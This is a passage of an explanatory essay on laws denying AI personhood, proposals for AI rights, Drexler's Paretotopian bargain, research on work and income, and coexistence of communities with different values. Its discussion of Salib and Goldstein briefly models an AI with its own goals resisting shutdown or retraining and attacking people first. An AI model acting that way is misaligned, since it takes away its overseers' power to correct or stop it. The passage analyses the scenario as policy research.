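| Liability | Owners or users answer for harm, and an AI system cannot | No, if the law makes someone else pay |
| Property and office | No AI owner, director, manager or spouse | Only in part, since a company can hold the rights instead |
| Special place of humans | AI systems are "nonsentient entities" in law | No, it needs a statement about what machines are |

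Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, worried that a company could blame its self-driving car for a crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). Under Ohio's bill, if a hospital used AI to translate a patient's instructions and a mistranslated dose injured him, the hospital could not blame the software. The developer would pay only if the system was defective. A freelance translator who delivered the same machine translation would also count as a user, so she might have to pay for the mistake instead of the developer.

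The law can make companies pay for harm their AI systems cause even if those systems are legal persons, just as it makes employers pay for much of the harm their employees do at work. But owners can avoid liability by putting a risky activity into a separate legal person with few assets. If an AI-run company has $50,000 and causes $2 million of damage, its victims lose $1.95 million unless the law holds the owner liable or requires insurance.

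Delaware may soon allow companies of roughly this kind. Its legislators expect to consider a bill in January 2027 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", run by an AI agent with no directors or employees. The company could own assets and go to court in its own name. According to WHYY's *'Not putting brakes on'*, the company would have one member, a person or another company, who would not owe its debts unless the member left it short of capital or used it to break the law. The state's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, says the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports that James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, fears the plan could protect AI companies and investors from responsibility for reckless acts.

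Tennessee's definition might not affect such a company, because the legal person would be the company and not the AI system that ran it. Ohio's clause against AI managers would stop people from forming one there. Lawmakers who want to keep AI systems from running companies therefore need rules about who may run and own them, because defining "person" does little to prevent it. They also need a narrower definition of AI than Ohio's. A cybersecurity specialist told lawmakers that the bill's definition would cover spellcheckers and satellite navigation, according to Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*.

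The third reason is mostly religious. When Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, was asked how he could be sure that AI would never have an inner life, he answered "imago dei", the belief that God made humans in his image. Pope Leo's argument from the same belief is safer, because it would still hold if a machine could feel. If Ohio wrote "nonsentient" into law, the special place of humans would seem to depend on a claim about machines that might be false. Tennessee's experience suggests that legislators can pass a law by a huge margin without such claims.

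### If AI systems came to have interests

In 2024, Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and the median member of the public put it at 30% and 60%. Scientists have no agreed test for subjective experience, so these guesses are better evidence of how open people are to the possibility than of whether such systems will exist. In both groups, more people supported than opposed protecting the welfare of such systems, but support was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment.

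A separate survey by Jacy Reese Anthis, Janet Pauketat and colleagues found that 71% of Americans thought sentient AI would deserve respect and 38% supported giving it legal rights, yet 69% wanted to ban it. As in the Corion experiments, people can worry about how a machine is treated and still not want it to exist.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) describes a choice between two risks. People could wrong millions of beings by refusing full rights to AI systems that turn out to deserve them, or sacrifice real human interests by granting full rights to systems that feel nothing. Bills like Ohio's carry the first risk and include no provision for new evidence.

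The Regulatory Review proposes that the bans either expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, or face a mandatory legislative review if a scientific body such as the National Academies issues a finding that calls for one. A review seems better for people worried about losing influence, because a ban would stay in force until legislators voted to change it. AI companies may be much richer in ten years, and they would only have to block renewal to end an expiring ban. The current bans have no expiry date, but according to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), Delaware's planned law would expire after 36 months unless the state extended it.

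### Rights as a reason to cooperate

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2024), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving AI systems limited rights whether or not they can feel. They imagine a capable system with goals of its own, which people would want to switch off or retrain. Suppose peace is worth 2 to each side, a surprise attack is worth 3 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Each side does better by attacking, whether the other keeps the peace (3 instead of 2) or attacks (1 instead of 0). So both attack, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had from peace.

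Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own what they earn and sue for harm, so that people and AI systems can trade. If trade adds 0.5 a year to each side's payoff for ten years, each side gets 7 from peace but only 3 from attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack still does better by striking first, so rights would give both sides a reason to cooperate only if each trusts the other to keep its promises. That reason would also disappear once people had nothing left that the AI systems wanted to buy.

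Hoel and Aguirre argue that almost any rights for AI would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. Aguirre also leads the institute behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which opposes AI personhood. The slide could begin with property. If an AI system with $1 million earned 20% a year and reinvested everything, it would have about $237 million after 30 years. A family that started with the same amount and earned the same return, but lived on half of that return, would have about $17 million. The AI system could also copy itself and spend its money on lawyers and lobbyists. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, warns that because law develops by analogy, courts might extend the rights of companies to AI. In the United States, those rights include political speech.

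Refusing these rights would not stop gradual disempowerment, because AI systems that obey their owners could also cause it. It would at least ensure that people own all the wealth, which voters could tax without having to decide whether a machine has a right to its money. Granting the rights would reduce people's influence and add little safety if AI systems reliably do what their owners want. But if the systems have their own goals and the means to resist, refusing them rights removes one peaceful way of dealing with them.

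Hoel and Aguirre also recommend designing AI systems with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. That could keep people from wronging a machine, but it would not solve the problem that worries Salib and Goldstein, because a system can pursue a goal without feeling anything. Delaware's companies would not test Salib and Goldstein's idea either. The AI agent would sign contracts, but the profits would go to the company's member, so the agent would have nothing of its own to lose.

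### Reserving roles for people

Other laws require a person to make certain decisions, without addressing the legal status of AI. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers on the decision of an AI system alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill with a similar rule in October 2025. Oklahoma's legislature did not pass its personhood bill but passed a law that stops schools from using AI as the main basis for grading pupils or holding them back a year, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Teachers there must also review AI output before using it in class.

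AI systems can displace people at work and at home without being legal persons. A translator can lose her clients to software that has no rights, and denying it rights may even make it a cheaper rival, because nobody has to pay it. A parent can lose her place in the same way. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that a psychologist at a hearing on the state's bills described how her 8-year-old daughter secretly asked a home smart assistant about bullying and within two days trusted it over her parents. Laws that deny AI personhood do more to protect people as citizens, because they keep machines from owning wealth or claiming political rights.

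A rule that requires a human to make the decision gives a worker someone to argue with and keeps at least one person employed to hear the argument. But the rule can become a formality. A manager who approves 240 dismissals in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, and he will probably accept whatever the system recommends. To have any effect, the law would have to require that he see the evidence, have time to read it and face no penalty for disagreeing with the system. Even then, it would not protect a worker whose manager thinks carefully and agrees that a machine does her job better.

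Legislators can repeal either kind of law by an ordinary vote. Employers have more reason to push to repeal the rules on human decisions, because those rules cost them money now, whereas almost nobody loses anything today from a ban on AI personhood. That helps explain votes like 94–2, and it means such majorities may not last once someone stands to make a lot of money from AI personhood.

Granting rights would be much harder to undo than denying them. If AI systems owned property and the state later took it away, their lawyers could demand compensation, and other people's contracts would depend on those rights. Removing the human role in a decision could also be hard to undo, because people might lose practice at making it. California could repeal its rule on dismissals in 2036 and pass it again in 2046, but by then few managers might have ever made such a decision themselves.

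## Drexler's proposal to make every group better off

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes something closer to a bargain than to a ban or a reserved role. In a London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) said that AI could multiply the world's productive capacity, so that every country, company and community would gain far more from a secure share than from fighting for the whole. He developed the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title.

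The name refers to the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If a new road helps a thousand drivers but ruins one farmer, it isn't a Pareto improvement unless someone compensates the farmer. Drexler's standard is slightly looser, because he looks for futures where almost everyone is better off than today and almost no one is worse off.

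### How growth changes the choice

Suppose two groups each have 1 unit of resources, and the total grows by 50%, to 3 units. If one group takes 90% of the new total, the other is left with 0.3 units, less than a third of what it had before, so it has good reason to resist. If the total grows to 1,000 units instead, and one group takes 90%, the other still gets 100 units, a hundred times what it had.

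Drexler also relies on diminishing returns, meaning each extra unit is worth less to people who already have a lot. Another $100,000 would transform the life of someone who has $100,000, but a person with $100 million would hardly notice it. Economists often represent this with a logarithm, so every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same value.

In this hypothetical example, the two groups can split the 1,000 units equally or fight over them. Each group values its holding at the base-10 logarithm of the number of units, so 1 unit is worth 0, 500 units are worth 2.70, and all 1,000 are worth 3.00. The winner of a fight takes everything, and the loser is left with 1 unit, the amount it had before the growth. A group with a chance *p* of winning can therefore expect 3.00 × *p* from fighting, which is more than the 2.70 from splitting only if *p* is above 90%.

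Few groups could be so sure of victory. Fighting also destroys resources, and if it destroyed half of them, even a certain winner would end up with 500 units, the same as it could have had by agreeing to share.

However, growth deters fighting in this example because each group has more to lose, not because the gain from winning shrinks. On a logarithmic scale, going from half of the total to all of it always adds 0.30, whether the total is 10 units or a million. Drexler concedes in a note to the essay that a logarithm alone doesn't support his argument. He thinks real people would be far keener to double an income of $100,000 than one of $100 million.

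That is plausible for someone who has $100,000 today, but a person who is used to having $100 million may badly want the second hundred million. Drexler acknowledges that his argument depends on decision-makers facing, in effect, a single choice about the whole expansion. If AI doubled the world's resources ten times over several decades, groups would face ten smaller contests, each more like the case of 50% growth. His proposal would therefore be harder to carry out in a slow transition, in which people could also lose their bargaining power, than in a fast one.

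### Fighting over rank

Rank is a positional good, so growth does not create more of it. Suppose each group also cares about one kind of relevance, namely how much its consent counts compared with the other group's. If it values this at 3 times its share of the total, an equal share is now worth 2.70 + 1.50 = 4.20, and the whole is worth 3.00 + 3.00 = 6.00. Defeat is still worth almost nothing, so fighting is better than sharing equally if the chance of winning is above 70%, compared with 90% before.

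The table shows the chance of winning above which a fight would pay, for different totals.

| Total after growth | If only resources matter | If resources and rank matter | If only rank matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 85% | 64% | 49% |
| 1,000 units | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 units | 95% | 80% | 50% |

Growth makes people less willing to fight over resources, but a group that cares only about rank would fight at roughly even odds no matter how many resources the world had. The prospect of destroying resources also deters such a group less. Even if a fight over 1,000 units destroyed half of them, a group that cared about both resources and rank would gain from fighting with a chance of winning above 74%.

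Drexler accepts that people's concern for status limits how far growth can align their goals, and he calls the desire for power over others "problematic". His partial answer is that everyone can become rich while the ranking stays the same. In the talk, he imagined billionaires building starships while the global poor had "only" orbital spacecraft.

This should reassure the people at the top. But a group offered 10% of the 1,000 units would gain from fighting with a 67% chance of winning if it cared only about resources. If it also cared about rank, a 38% chance would be enough. Poor groups seldom have even those odds, so an unequal settlement might last a long time without being acceptable to them.

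Many kinds of relevance are not positional. No other mother loses anything when the translator's daughter needs her. When a machine takes over the translator's work, nobody else becomes more needed, so nobody has gained relevance that they could give back to her. Even a fair bargain between groups would not help her with this loss.

### Security and plans made in advance

The equal share in the example is worth 2.70 only if the group can keep it. If there is a 20% chance that the other group will later seize it and leave only 1 unit, the share is worth 2.16, and fighting first becomes the better choice once the chance of winning exceeds 72%, rather than 90%. Making the share secure would do more for peace than increasing the total a thousandfold, to a million units, because security would return that threshold to 90%, while the increase would raise it only to 76%.

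Drexler is aware of this problem, which is worse if each side's preparations for defence look like preparations for attack, a situation strategists call the security dilemma. He thinks advanced technology could make purely defensive systems possible, so that one country's wealth need not threaten another, but his 2024 essay states this without a full argument. In 2025 he argued in the newsletter *AI Prospects* that uncertainty about military AI favours cooperation over trying to win an arms race. That is advice for governments, and better defences against foreign armies would not stop the translator's own government from cutting her income.

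Drexler also wants people to prepare agreements before they need them. He thinks the technologies that serious people find credible do not yet overlap with those that physics and engineering allow, so officials won't plan for extreme abundance. He suggests starting with milder cases, such as cheap solar power and widespread automation. Experts and unofficial negotiators could draft agreements that governments could treat as contingency plans. When AI visibly overturned the old assumptions, many institutions would already have a plan, and each would know that the others had it too.

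That shared knowledge matters because a group that expects its rival to fight may attack first, even if both would prefer to share. But the people who must live under the agreement also need to trust it. Drexler says the plans should suit the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, and he wants planners to understand each group's concerns in its own terms. The rural poor are the least likely of these to be represented when the plans are made. A congregation that first heard of the plan in the middle of a crisis might well suspect that the other groups had made it at its expense.

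Frightened people will also compare the plan with their lives now. In his 2024 essay, Drexler expects deep disruption in every future with very capable technology and calls it "in practice a moot point" whether any such future is better than the present. That makes sense if nobody can stop the technology. But people who think they can stop it, like the signatories who want to prohibit superintelligence, would want him to answer that question first.

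### Can an income replace being needed?

The best-known study of what people lose along with a job comes from Marienthal, an Austrian town whose only factory closed in the Great Depression. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published the study in 1933. One woman told them that the day she returned to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money". Jahoda later argued that work commonly provides five things people need besides pay: a structure for their time, wider social contact, a shared purpose, a recognised place in society and regular activity.

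Lazarsfeld also co-wrote a 1938 review of more than 100 studies from the Depression, which found that unemployment tended to make people apathetic rather than politically radical. If that happened during the AI transition, people who lost their jobs might do less to defend their place as citizens. But the families of Marienthal lost their wages as well as their work, so the Marienthal study cannot show which loss caused the harm.

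In October 2020, the public employment service began offering a job to everyone who had been out of work for at least nine months and lived in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. For *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), Kasy and Lehner randomly chose which half of the first 62 participants would start four months before the rest. Most participants joined a new social enterprise, where they looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and restored furniture. Nobody who was offered a job turned it down.

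In February 2021, those who had started scored 0.68 and those still waiting scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined Jahoda's five benefits with freedom from financial strain. Social recognition improved by 0.14. Shared purpose and time structure improved by only 0.06 and 0.05, which could be due to chance. Anxiety and depression did not clearly change. Only 43 people answered these questions, but a comparison with unemployed people in similar towns found benefits of about the same size a year later.

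The programme was also fairly cheap, partly because participants claimed fewer benefits. Over its three and a half years, the authorities spent €1,092 a month per person, compared with €850 in the other towns. The European Union later provided €23 million for further pilots, according to WU Vienna's *Economics of Inequality*.

Participants' monthly income also rose, from €888 to €1,280, and the largest improvement on the scale was in financial strain. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from the money. To separate the effect of the job from that of the money, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same income without a job.

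*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) compared paid work with cash alone among 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. One group worked about three days a week for two months, walking around their part of the camp and counting what their neighbours were doing. Another group received the same pay without the work, and a third received only a small fee for answering surveys. Compared with the third group, work improved an index of mental well-being by 0.21 units, while cash improved it by 0.06, which could have been chance. After the two months, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week for nothing. Of these, 77% would have given up about $2.50 for an easier activity, roughly as much as the average participant had saved when the study began.

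The workers also felt more valuable to their families, which comes close to relevance as a parent or carer. Cash did not provide this feeling to the same degree, even though it could buy the same food. The researchers found little sign that the benefit came from meeting people or serving the community. They had created the job for the experiment, so work can help people even when it does not arise from ordinary demand, though it may still have to seem useful to them.

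Hussam and colleagues warn against applying these results elsewhere. Refugees in the camps had no legal right to work, only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month, and 78% met the criteria for depression. A retired teacher with a garden and grandchildren might gain far less from such a job.

Cash trials in rich countries had mixed results. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 who received $50 a month. The larger payment raised well-being only in the first year. Its recipients worked one to two hours less a week and spent most of that time on leisure, not childcare or study. OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, and the idea for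 the study came from Sam Altman's belief that people may need a basic income as AI replaces them at work.

A German trial was more encouraging. DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* reports that 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found that recipients felt more in control of their lives, gave more to others and spent more time with friends. Their mental health also improved and stayed better for at least 18 months after the payments ended. But Frankfurt School (2025) reports that the trial chose people with jobs, and WU Vienna reports that the vast majority kept working, so the trial doesn't show whether money can replace a working life.

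None of these studies can show what would happen in a society that doesn't need anyone to work. In the Austrian job programme and the American and German cash trials, participants lived in countries where most adults still worked, and the cash recipients knew that the payments would end, so they had reason to keep their skills up. Few people in the refugee camps or in Marienthal in the 1930s had work, but people there were also poor, and the world outside still depended on human labour. The evidence from unemployed people may overstate the harm of living in such a society, because some of the pain of unemployment comes from feeling like a failure next to neighbours who have work. If nobody had work, that comparison would disappear, and friends would be free during the day.

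In another respect, the evidence gives too much reason for hope. The social enterprise in Gramatneusiedl could create jobs because the town had gardens and elderly people that nobody was looking after. If machines did that work well, the organisers would have to find people who preferred human help or invent tasks that nobody needed.

An income might help people replace some of the things on Jahoda's list. It gives them time to join a congregation or choir, which can provide a timetable, company and something to do. Recognition and a shared purpose are harder to get alone, because both depend on others valuing what a person contributes. The translator may manage well, since her congregation will still need someone to teach its children and visit the sick. But a colleague whose only close ties were to her clients would need more than an income.

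### Trading between values

Drexler's argument is less reassuring to people who fear for their values. A community could receive its full share of 1,000 units and still see its children leave the faith. Some people hope that groups will agree about values once they stop competing for money and have superintelligent advisers. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons to doubt this.

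People with very different beliefs agree today on the value of health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. The translator's congregation and her secular neighbours all want a good hospital. Once everyone is healthy, they would have to decide what a healthy life is for, and they disagree about that. Forethought compares them to people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles. AI advisers could widen their disagreements, because people may choose advisers that start from their own beliefs, as politicians do now.

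Some of today's agreement comes from outside pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A community that could produce everything it needed would have less reason to please outsiders.

Wealth may not make people much more generous, either. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which could earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. People can also find new positional goods at any level of wealth. In the essay's example, cosmic rivals compete to own the most galaxy-sized works of art.

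Groups that disagree can still trade. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to start recycling if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. The gains are largest when groups care about different things.

Suppose a religious community and a group of environmentalists share a valley. The community values a weekly day without machines at 80 points and a wild forest at 20, while the environmentalists value them the other way round. If each side gets half of what it wants on both questions, each has 50 points. If the community gets its day and the environmentalists get their forest, each has 80. A rival denomination that also values the forest at 20 but wants a different holy day would have more in common with the community than the environmentalists do, but less to trade with it. If the valley can have only one such day a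 week, one denomination gets 80 points and the other gets 20, or they compromise at 50 each.

Some arrangements can satisfy two views. For example, people who care only about happiness and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to build a society that is both happy and wise. Forethought also thinks superintelligent systems could find such deals with little effort and make contracts that nobody could break. This would help groups that don't trust each other, as long as they all trusted the systems that enforced the contracts.

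Trade works only for people willing to put a price on what they value, and the translator might refuse to bargain over her children's religious education. In a 2007 study, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals. Among people who considered the disputed issues sacred, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence, while a symbolic sacrifice by the other side reduced both. Religious communities might likewise respond better to an AI company that gave up something it valued than to one that offered them more money.

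Drexler's argument relies on diagrams and Forethought's relies on thought experiments, so neither shows that the public would accept a settlement meant to make every group better off. The Future of Life Institute's poll doesn't show this either, because voters who favoured sharing the benefits of AI did not have to say what they would give up.

### Threats and concentrated power

A group that knows what others care about can also threaten it. Suppose a developer with no interest in religion bought the hill where the translator's congregation prays and threatened to build a casino there, which he might never have wanted, unless the congregation paid him. The more the congregation loved the hill, the more he could demand. Communities with strong values would therefore have reason to hide them, which would make honest trade harder.

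Forethought worries that even a small share of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future, at least if terrible things count for more than good ones. Even if nobody carried out a threat, scrupulous people could lose most of what they own, because they would pay when threatened but would not threaten others. Forethought doubts that all sides would agree to a law against such threats, or that the law would last.

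Concentrated power is a more familiar obstacle. If a few people control nearly everything, most communities may have no one to represent their values, and a group with nothing to offer cannot trade. Spreading power among voters doesn't fully solve this, because a majority can ban something that matters much more to a minority. In the valley, secular voters might abolish the day without machines just because they found it inconvenient.

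The date of the bargain also affects who gets what. People who are not yet rich mostly want things they can have enough of, such as security, health and a good home, and in return for these they might leave the rest to others. Once they have those things, they may want more without limit, and the same deal would no longer satisfy them. This supports Drexler's advice to draft agreements early. But an early agreement would bind people who have had little time to think about what they want from such a future. If nobody could revise it later, it would be a form of value lock-in, and the translator's grandchildren would have to live by terms they might never have accepted.

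## Proposals for communities that live by different values

Groups that cannot agree on values through bargaining might still be able to live side by side. Several thinkers want people to stop looking for values that suit everyone and let each community keep its own under a few common rules, such as a ban on attacking neighbours and a right for members to leave. The translator's congregation could then raise its children without AI tutors while a town across the river let AI systems run its schools. This requires less than an overlapping consensus, because people have to follow the common rules but don't have to believe they are right.

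### Nozick's framework for utopia

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the idea its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick was a libertarian who thought the state should do little more than protect people's lives, liberty, property and contracts. He knew this sounded uninspiring, so he ended the book by describing how people under such a state could found socialist communes, monasteries or any other community people would join. Anyone who disliked one community could move to another.

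Nozick's main argument was that nobody knows enough to design one society for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* recounts that he asked readers to picture cavemen meeting to plan the best possible society for all time, and to consider whether the readers' own plans were any less comical. The argument is even stronger for the AI transition, because nobody has lived in a world where machines do most of the work.

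Nozick sorted utopians by how they treat people who disagree. Some only want to live in their own ideal community, some hope to persuade everyone else to join, and some would force them to. He would restrain only the last group. Under this rule, a religious congregation could send preachers to a neighboring town, but the town could not make the congregation's children use its AI tutors.

Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that members' choice to stay in a community suggests it suits them only if they could leave without great loss and nobody would stop them. A woman who would be happier elsewhere may stay because leaving would mean losing her house and family. Real communities also interfere with each other, unlike the imaginary worlds Nozick began with.

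It may be that few people want to move even when they can. In 1978 Nozick noted that about 6% of Israeli adults had chosen to live on a kibbutz, a communal settlement. Joining one meant giving up a home and private income, so the figure may understate how many people liked the idea. Still, the figure suggests that a right to found a community without AI would directly help only a small share of the people who fear AI.

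### The patchwork quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to AI systems in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they wrote in their own name. They took the quilt metaphor from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth.

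Leibo and colleagues reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and no bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single ethics. They think people can build a theory of safe AI without this assumption, just as mathematicians can build a consistent geometry with or without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. They also doubt that the assumption is true, since many disagreements persist among people who have plenty of education, information and time.

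Leibo and colleagues mainly argue against "coherent extrapolated volition", which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under his proposal, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on that. A reader on an internet forum objected that the system would act only where those wishes already agreed, so it would not impose agreement on anyone. Leibo and colleagues replied that somebody would still have to work out where people agree, and would do so with the assumptions of their own culture.

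Present disagreement about values is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have found humanity's shared values, but it doesn't show that there are none. Nobody has observed people reasoning under ideal conditions, so we can't tell from today's disagreements whether they would agree if they did. The practical advice is the same either way, because any arrangement for coexistence has to work for people as they are.

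The paper uses political theorist Michael Walzer's distinction between thin and thick morality to explain why neutrality is so hard. Thin morality consists of principles that most cultures could accept, such as preventing harm. Thick morality consists of the detailed rules and ideals of one way of life. People find it hard to tell which of their own rules are thin and which are thick. The translator's son may get the same scolding for hitting his sister as for writing on the Sabbath, so both rules will feel equally basic to him. Engineers who try to give a chatbot only thin principles have the same difficulty, and may pass on the thick morality of their own city without noticing.

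Leibo and colleagues therefore judge an AI system by whether it behaves appropriately for its setting. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers would be unacceptable from one that gives technical support. If developers don't know whether a system is talking to someone in a quiet library or a crowd in a casino, they make it bland enough for the library. Leibo and colleagues would prefer many specialised systems, which could all start from the same general model, and they propose four principles for designing them. For the translator's family, these principles would work roughly as follows.

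| Principle | What it could mean for an AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The tutor knows it is talking to a nine-year-old from an observant family on a Friday evening |
| Community customisation | The congregation decides how it answers questions about God, within limits set by the wider society |
| Continual adaptation | Praise and complaints keep changing how it behaves |
| Polycentric governance | Parents, the school, the developer and a regulator each decide some things, and none decides everything |

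The translator would gain much more control over the tutor than she has now, but her family would lose some privacy, since the tutor would have to know a great deal about her children. Leibo and colleagues suggest technical protections, such as processing the data on the family's own device. They say less about who speaks for a community. If the elders' complaints shape the tutor more than a doubting 15-year-old's questions do, it will learn to side with the elders.

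Another forum reader, who expected superhuman AI before 2028, complained that making chatbots polite in different settings missed the danger. Leibo and colleagues answered that the harm from inappropriate behaviour will grow as people give AI systems more authority. They accept that developers will never perfectly match a system's goals to what people want, and rely on institutions to keep any person, group or AI system from becoming powerful enough to threaten the rest.

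### Domination and erosion

A patchwork of communities could fail in two ways. One government, company or AI system could become strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. Or competition could force each community to abandon whatever slowed it down, such as a day of rest or human teachers, even if nobody dominated. Gradual disempowerment is mainly a failure of the second kind. Preventing the second failure can bring on the first, because an authority strong enough to restrain competition might also be strong enough to take over.

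Domination need not involve breaking any rules. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to fill their homes and warehouses with paperclips. Most liberals would say this is the group's own business. Carlsmith calls the urge to stop them a "meddling preference", a wish about what others do within their own boundaries (the property, bodies and private lives that are theirs to control). He contrasts the group with an AI system that kills everyone to make paperclips, which violates all of these boundaries.

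Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip lovers are also cleverer and better organised than everyone else. If they start with 1% of the world's wealth, and it grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 3%, they will own half of everything in about 70 years. They will have robbed nobody, and everyone else may be richer than ever. He thinks it would be a catastrophic waste if nearly all the resources within reach became paperclips. But he sees this as losing a competition, which doesn't justify the kind of force people may use against an invader.

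A community could therefore respect every boundary and still become dominant. To prevent that, the common rules would have to limit lawful growth, for instance with a steep tax on the largest fortunes. Nozick would have called such a tax unjust. Yet without one, the translator's congregation could keep all its rights and still end up with no influence outside its valley.

Preventing erosion requires communities to make agreements and keep them. Suppose a delivery company's drones disturb the congregation's Sabbath. Quiet is worth $50,000 a year to the congregation, and flying another route would cost the company $20,000, so both could gain from a deal. If lawyers charge $40,000 to arrange it, nobody will bother, because the deal is worth only $30,000. If AI negotiators could arrange it for $1,000, the two sides would have $29,000 to share. Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote the quilt paper, calls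 this "Coasean bargaining at scale", after Ronald Coase, an economist who studied how the cost of making deals can prevent them.

AI could also make it easier for each side to learn the facts and decide what it wants before negotiating. Communities that made such agreements easily could form an alliance and spend part of the gains on protection that everyone needs, such as secure software and early warning of epidemics, and the rest on benefits for members. The protection would make attacks less worthwhile, and the benefits would attract new members, perhaps including AI systems that had more to gain from trade than from conquest. Rival companies could even keep a day of rest if each could verify that the others did too.

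This could work only if defence is not much harder than attack and no one gains a decisive lead before the alliance is strong. A sudden jump in what AI can do might give one party that lead. Bargaining also favours those with money. The congregation might resent paying for a quiet Sabbath it thinks it is owed, and a poorer one could not afford it. A community that refuses AI would have no AI negotiator unless it let an outsider use one on its behalf.

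### The Old Order Amish

The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, have lived by different rules from their neighbours for generations. They travel by horse and buggy, do not connect their homes to the electricity grid, and decide as a community which new technologies to allow. But many use hospitals, and many will ride in a car if somebody else owns and drives it.

In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would draw the children away from the faith. A court fined each father $5. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled that the state could not force the fathers to send their children back.

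The exemption covered only a year or two of schooling, and Chief Justice Warren Burger doubted that many other groups could qualify. He wrote that if the Amish had rejected modern life for personal and philosophical reasons, as the writer Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Constitution's protection of religion would not have covered them. A new community that refused AI would struggle to meet the Court's conditions.

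| What the Court relied on in 1972 | Would a community that refused AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Nearly 300 years as a distinct religious group | Only if it grew out of an older one |
| A religious reason for refusing | Some members would, but others would fear for their jobs or their minds |
| Members who supported themselves and rejected public welfare | Hard to keep up if machines can undercut them in every market |
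| Practical training that prepared children for adult life | For life in the community, but perhaps not outside it |

The fathers won partly because their way of life cost other people little. A congregation living on a public income funded by taxes on AI companies could not make that argument.

The children bore some of the risk. Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, pointed out that only one of the three had testified about what she wanted, and he wanted the lower court to ask the other two. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer would have to break with the Amish. Torah Bontrager, who ran away from her Amish family at 15 and later graduated from Columbia University, has campaigned to overturn the ruling.

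The Amish baptise people only when they are old enough to choose, and the great majority of young people raised in the faith join. Those who leave before baptism are not formally shunned, though those who leave afterwards usually are. Young people therefore have a real choice, but by the time they make it they have already missed high school. Bader's argument implies that we can't infer from the high rate of joining how many stay because they like the life and how many because they are unprepared for any other.

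The case may also matter for AI in schools. In 2025 the Supreme Court relied on it when it ruled that religious parents in Maryland could withdraw their children from lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters while their lawsuit continued. The translator could use a similar argument against an AI tutor in a public school. A parent whose only objection was that the tutor made children lazy would have a much weaker claim.

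### Could a community that refused AI last?

A community without AI could not protect itself against drones or cyberattacks designed by AI, so it would depend on others for its defence. The Amish refuse military service, and the American armed forces protect them anyway. But a community without AI would have little power to object if its protector later attached conditions. Several competing protectors would be safer than one, as long as they didn't fight over the community's land.

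The protection would also cost money. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas objected to Nozick that even a minimal state needs taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little more than they use. The Amish pay income and property taxes, but since 1965 many self-employed Amish have been exempt from Social Security tax because their church looks after its own members.

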